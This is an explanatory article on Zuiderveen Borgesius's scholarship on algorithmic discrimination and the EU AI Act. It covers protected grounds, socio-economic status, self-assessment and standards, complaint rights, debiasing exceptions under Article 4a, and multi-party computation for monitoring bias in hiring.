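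Lawmakers could close the gap by protecting more grounds. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2022), which Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote with Janneke Gerards, compares three systems of non-discrimination law to see which would best suit algorithms that sort people by characteristics such as browser type or house number.

The EU's non-discrimination directives use closed lists of protected characteristics. A closed list is predictable, but lawmakers cannot name every category that an algorithm might find. Protection is also uneven, because the directives forbid shops to discriminate by ethnicity or gender but cover religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment. Many member states go further.

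The EU Charter has an open list, which forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. An open list can cover a house number, but Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that nobody could sensibly read it as a ban on all distinctions. A hospital, for example, must be able to choose a surgeon by her diplomas. The more grounds the law covers, the more it must rely on a general test of justification to separate unfair distinctions from ordinary ones. Opening the list would therefore reduce the third weakness but worsen the first.

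Zuiderveen Borgesius has also proposed separate rules for each sector, because a chess computer and a system that predicts crime pose very different risks. He wants lawmakers to ask what a sector's existing rules are meant to achieve, what risks algorithms bring, and whether they undermine those aims. In insurance, customers share the cost of bad luck, and very precise premiums could make cover unaffordable for people with high risks. In criminal law, the presumption of innocence matters more, and a wrong prediction can lead to an arrest. Sector rules can be more precise than an open list, but each takes time to write, and practices that lawmakers haven't examined stay legal. In 2026 he still gave priority to enforcing existing law, including the AI Act's rules against bias, and described new rules as a possible longer-term step.

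### Should the law protect people against discrimination for being poor?

The gap he has returned to most often concerns poverty. In a draft paper that he presented in May 2026, he and Philipp Hacker explore two options, according to the abstract IViR published. The EU could make socio-economic status a protected ground, or adopt specific accommodation measures that go beyond a ban on discrimination.

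The case for acting is that AI can make existing inequality worse. Personalised prices can be higher for poor people, and governments that use AI against fraud may focus more on welfare claimants than on wealthier people who avoid taxes. In 2012 journalists found that several American online stores charged more in the countryside, where customers had few other shops nearby. Rural Americans were poorer on average, so poorer people tended to pay more. But Zuiderveen Borgesius cautioned in 2020 that most stores did not seem to personalise prices, and that it was unclear whether the practice would mostly harm the poor or the rich.

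One objection to making socio-economic status a protected ground is that prices and credit ordinarily depend on people's means. Students and pensioners get discounts partly because they tend to have less money, and a bank has to consider income before it grants a mortgage. If socio-economic status were protected on the same terms as ethnicity, refusing a loan because of a low income could count as direct discrimination, which companies generally cannot justify. Lawmakers would need to allow companies to justify such decisions, as EU law already does for some differences in treatment by age at work. A bank could then consider income when it predicts repayment, but a shop would find it harder to justify charging poor people more because they have no alternative.

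He had raised a related problem himself in 2020. If the law protected "wealth", rich people could claim that progressive taxes discriminate against them. Protecting only people with a low socio-economic status would avoid this, but the law would then have to define low status. A person's income, savings, education and occupation can indicate different statuses, and income can change within a month.

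A ban on discrimination does not help someone who cannot afford a price that is the same for everyone, but accommodation measures could. Disability law already requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers. A comparable duty might require an energy supplier to accept smaller advance payments from households that cannot afford the usual amount. However, companies could pass the costs on to other customers, including people who are only slightly better off.

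## What has he argued about the EU AI Act, and what did the law do?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft banned a few practices, set detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, required disclosure for some others, such as chatbots and deepfakes, and left the rest to voluntary codes. Most duties fell on the provider, roughly the organisation that develops a system, and far fewer on the organisation that uses it, which the adopted Act calls the deployer.

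In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) approved of setting stricter requirements for greater risks. They also welcomed the idea of banning some practices, and a public database of high-risk systems that could help outsiders find illegal ones. Even an employer that built hiring software for its own use would have to register it. But they thought the Commission had assembled the draft from laws that fitted together badly, above all product safety law from the 1980s. They warned that the draft might do more to deregulate AI than to regulate it.

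The EU adopted the Act in 2024 after many changes. Some of the changes address points made in the paper, but the EU's data protection authorities and many campaign groups had raised similar points, so the overlap does not prove that the paper had any influence.

### Bans with gaps

The draft banned manipulative AI systems only if they were intended to distort people's behaviour and were likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that few vendors would admit to such an intention, and that harm often builds up slowly, without any single serious event. They thought one of the Commission's examples, an inaudible sound that makes truck drivers drive longer than is safe, bordered on fantasy. They also thought the ban added little to existing consumer law.

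The ban on social scoring, or rating how trustworthy people are, applied only to public authorities, although losing access to a private delivery or telecoms service can also do serious damage. The ban on police facial recognition covered live identification in public places, but not searching recorded footage afterwards, for example to identify protesters. European firms could also keep selling live systems to oppressive governments abroad.

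Article 5 of the adopted Act closes several of these gaps. It covers manipulative techniques that distort behaviour, even if that was not the aim, and significant harm of any type. It also bans social scoring by companies, and it bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. The draft had only required users of emotion recognition to tell people about it, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared would lend legitimacy to a technology with hardly any scientific basis. But the police may still search recorded footage under certain conditions, and the ban on live identification does not stop exports of the technology.

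In July 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans are due to apply from 2 December 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, a provider can break the ban without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A vendor therefore cannot escape the ban by denying intent, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius feared vendors of manipulative systems would do.

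### Providers that check themselves

For high-risk systems, the draft used the EU's method for toys and lifts. The manufacturer checks its own product against the legal requirements, attaches a CE mark and may then sell it throughout the EU. Medicines, by contrast, need approval from a public authority. Under the draft, a provider of hiring software would assess its own software. Only certain biometric systems would need an outside certifier, and only until technical standards for them existed.

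Those standards matter because the legal requirements are broad. For example, providers must use sufficiently representative training data, but the law does not specify how to measure representativeness. The Commission can ask two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that fill in the details. Providers that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the law. They may instead interpret the law themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the real rule-making to happen in these organisations.

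They saw this as a legitimacy problem. Industry lobbies the standards bodies, consumer organisations often lack the money and expertise to take part, and the European Parliament cannot veto the result. Even a standard for trampolines involves judgements about acceptable risk, but one for hiring software might have to address how large a difference between ethnic groups is acceptable. The standards bodies had no experience with fundamental rights.

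The adopted Act largely kept this system. Under Article 43, providers of hiring software still assess themselves. Article 40 calls for balanced representation when organisations write standards, and Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications if suitable standards are missing.

The European Union gave the late arrival of the standards as one reason for the 2026 amendment, along with delays in setting up national supervision. The requirements for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. This supports the claim that the standards are less voluntary than they look, because lawmakers postponed the requirements partly because the standards were missing, even though the law lets providers comply without them.

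Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also pointed out that the division between providers and users did not suit general-purpose AI well. A business that adapted a model such as GPT-3 could become responsible for assessing a system it did not understand. The adopted Act gives the makers of such models separate duties, including supplying documentation to businesses that build on the models.

### What can a rejected applicant do?

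The draft gave people affected by AI systems no right to complain to a regulator or to sue under the Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius contrasted this with the GDPR, under which complaints by individuals have led to important court rulings when regulators hesitated to act against large technology companies. They also doubted that product safety authorities could look for fake images on social networks or examine welfare systems. The Commission expected each member state to need 1 to 25 extra staff for all enforcement, an estimate Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius called "dangerously optimistic".

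Margot Kaminski, an American scholar of law and technology, reviewed the paper in October 2021 for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend recent work. She called it evenhanded and a much-needed guide. Praise is normal there, so her reservation is more informative. She wanted more in it about the people affected. The paper treated the missing rights mainly as poor regulatory design, whereas she thought the omission would shock anyone used to the GDPR. She also wondered whether other EU laws might make up for it.

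The adopted Act gives affected people more rights than the proposal did. Under Article 85, anyone who has reason to think someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces it. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article, unlike the GDPR, does not give the person a right to challenge the authority's response in court. Article 86 lets people ask an organisation that uses an AI system to explain a decision that significantly affects them. It covers decisions that used the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act. A rejected job applicant could therefore ask the employer what role the software played and what the main elements of the decision were. The answer would not necessarily reveal how other applicants fared, which she would need to know to show indirect discrimination.

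Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies mainly to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer does not have to make this assessment for its hiring software. But Article 26 requires every deployer of a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had criticised the draft for including that wording only in the preamble.

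The 2026 amendment also moves some enforcement from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The office will supervise many systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms. This may help enforce the law against the largest technology companies, but national authorities, whose resources were the original concern, will still supervise most hiring software.

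### Can a country set stricter rules?

When an EU law fully harmonises a subject, member states may not add stricter rules. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the draft might do this for all AI systems, although most of its requirements covered only high-risk ones. A country could then be unable to regulate a system for which the EU had set no requirements, for example by limiting its carbon emissions. They also doubted whether existing French rules on transparency about government algorithms could stay in force. They were more certain that the draft would block national rules on selling AI systems than national rules on using them.

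The adopted Act allows stricter national rules in specific areas. Article 2 allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better when employers use AI, and Article 5 allows stricter national rules on live biometric identification by the police. But the Act contains no general permission, and its preamble still says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises it. The concern is therefore much weaker for AI at work than for, for example, car insurance.

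### Testing for bias without knowing ethnicity

Even a well-funded regulator needs data to find discrimination. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company, and its software selects 100 of them for interviews. It selects 9 of the 300 applicants with an immigrant background (3%) and 91 of the other 700 (13%). This difference would be a reason to investigate, though not proof of illegal discrimination. But if the company doesn't know who has an immigrant background, it can see only that the software selected 10% of all applicants.

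In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) concluded that the GDPR usually prevents such tests, because ethnicity is a special category of data. The company could ask applicants for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. The EU and its member states can create further exceptions under the GDPR, but had not created one for this purpose. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius therefore disagreed with scholars of non-discrimination law who seemed to think that organisations could already collect the data. The problem does not arise for age and gender, which are protected grounds but not special categories of data.

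They then set out the arguments about a debiasing exception, a legal permission to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias in AI systems. The main argument in favour is that organisations could find and correct unintended discrimination before it harms anyone. Testing might also make people trust AI systems more.

On the other hand, collecting data about ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation interferes with privacy even if nobody misuses the data. The data can leak, and a company might claim to be testing for bias while using them for something else. Even with the data, an organisation might not have been able to remove the bias, because the techniques were still immature.

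They found valid arguments on both sides. The strength of each argument depends partly on the organisation. A large employer can keep the test data away from its recruiters and compare thousands of applicants. A firm with 20 applicants would take on the same privacy risk and learn almost nothing, because a single decision could reverse the result.

### From the 2021 draft to Article 4a

The Commission's draft contained a debiasing exception more than a year before van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius first put their paper online in 2022, so the idea did not come from them. In 2021, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had pointed out that only providers could use the exception, and only for high-risk systems.

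Article 10(5) of the 2024 Act kept both limits. It allowed providers to use special categories of data only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only under these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective;
- technical measures limit reuse and protect the data, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access;
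- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the storage period ends;
- the provider records why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The rest of the GDPR continued to apply, as van Bekkum stressed in his thesis.

An employer that merely bought hiring software could not rely on this exception, although it can cause bias itself, for example by setting the software to prefer nearby applicants in an area where few people from an ethnic minority live. The European Union gave bias caused by deployers as one reason for the new Article 4a, which replaced the earlier exception on 27 July 2026. Deployers of high-risk systems may now use special categories of data too, and so may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may do so only where strictly necessary to deal with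 bias that is likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The conditions of Article 10(5) still apply. A dating app such as Breeze, which is not a high-risk system, could not have used the 2024 exception but may now qualify.

Article 10(5) was due to apply in August 2026 with the other high-risk requirements. Postponing them all together would have left providers without a legal basis for testing their systems in the meantime. Article 4a applies immediately, so providers can prepare.

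The Commission proposed a wider exception that would allow organisations to use the data where "necessary", a lower threshold than the existing requirement of strict necessity. The National Law Review reported that in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter requirement, clearly limiting the exception's scope and providing robust safeguards. The adopted text requires strict necessity but covers as many kinds of organisations as the Commission wanted. Its effect will largely depend on how regulators apply that requirement to the thousands of organisations that the 2024 exception did not cover.

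### Selection tools at the Dutch tax authority

One such organisation may be the Dutch tax authority, which uses more than 100 automated tools to select people and businesses for checks. In a letter published on 11 March 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) accepted that the tax authority needs automated selection. But it insisted that the tax authority prevent discrimination when developing, using and recalibrating the tools, and warned that delays in changing them could lead to heavier enforcement measures.

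According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' 2026 plans, the tax authority will check all the tools against the GDPR and adapt them where necessary. It must be able to justify its selection criteria objectively. The regulator also promised guidance on using special categories of data in bias tests.

Article 4a may not permit such tests for every tool, because it covers only AI systems and models. A simple rule written by officials, such as selecting everyone who claims a deduction above a fixed amount, would probably fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The rule could still affect one ethnic group more than others, and the tax authority would need another legal basis to test it.

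### Monitoring hiring without seeing the data

Zuiderveen Borgesius also helped to develop a way to compare groups of applicants without letting the employer see anyone's ethnicity. He, Baranowska and colleagues designed it for monitoring hiring systems that are already in use (*Co-designing for Compliance*, 2026). The AI Act requires providers to do such monitoring, but the researchers read its debiasing exception as covering only the data used to train, validate and test a system, not its later decisions. They read the proposed 2026 amendment the same way, before it was final. For providers of high-risk systems, Article 4a still refers to the rules on those data, so it remains unclear whether the exception covers this monitoring.

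They therefore rely on consent, but try to remove the pressure on applicants. An independent third party, such as a research centre, asks for the data after applicants have heard the result, and the employer never learns who agreed.

The method is a form of multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. Suppose the code for an applicant's ethnic group is 3. The third party picks a random number, say 58, and adds it to the code. It sends the employer 61, keeps −58 and deletes the original code. Neither number alone reveals the group, but they add up to 3. Software then combines the numbers in encrypted form with the employer's records of who was selected, and releases only aggregate figures, such as each group's selection rate. For applicants who decline, the third party creates a dummy code, which the calculation leaves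 out.

The researchers tested this at InfoJobs, a large European job site whose staff co-wrote the paper. The system processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 people in about 46 minutes, which is good evidence that such calculations are practical at scale. But the test used age and gender, which applicants had already given the site voluntarily, and InfoJobs itself acted as the third party. The researchers did not test whether applicants would reveal their ethnicity, or whether two separate organisations could run the system together. The privacy protection also fails if the employer and the third party secretly combine their numbers.

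Relying on voluntary answers will also skew the results if members of a minority are less willing to share their data, or if rejected applicants are more willing. A related study, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026), also identifies finding a third party that applicants trust as a practical problem. Small numbers make the results uncertain too. If 100 people from one group take part and the software selected 10 of them, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points either way. Even a clear difference between groups would not settle whether the employer broke the law, because EU law sets no fixed limit for such differences.
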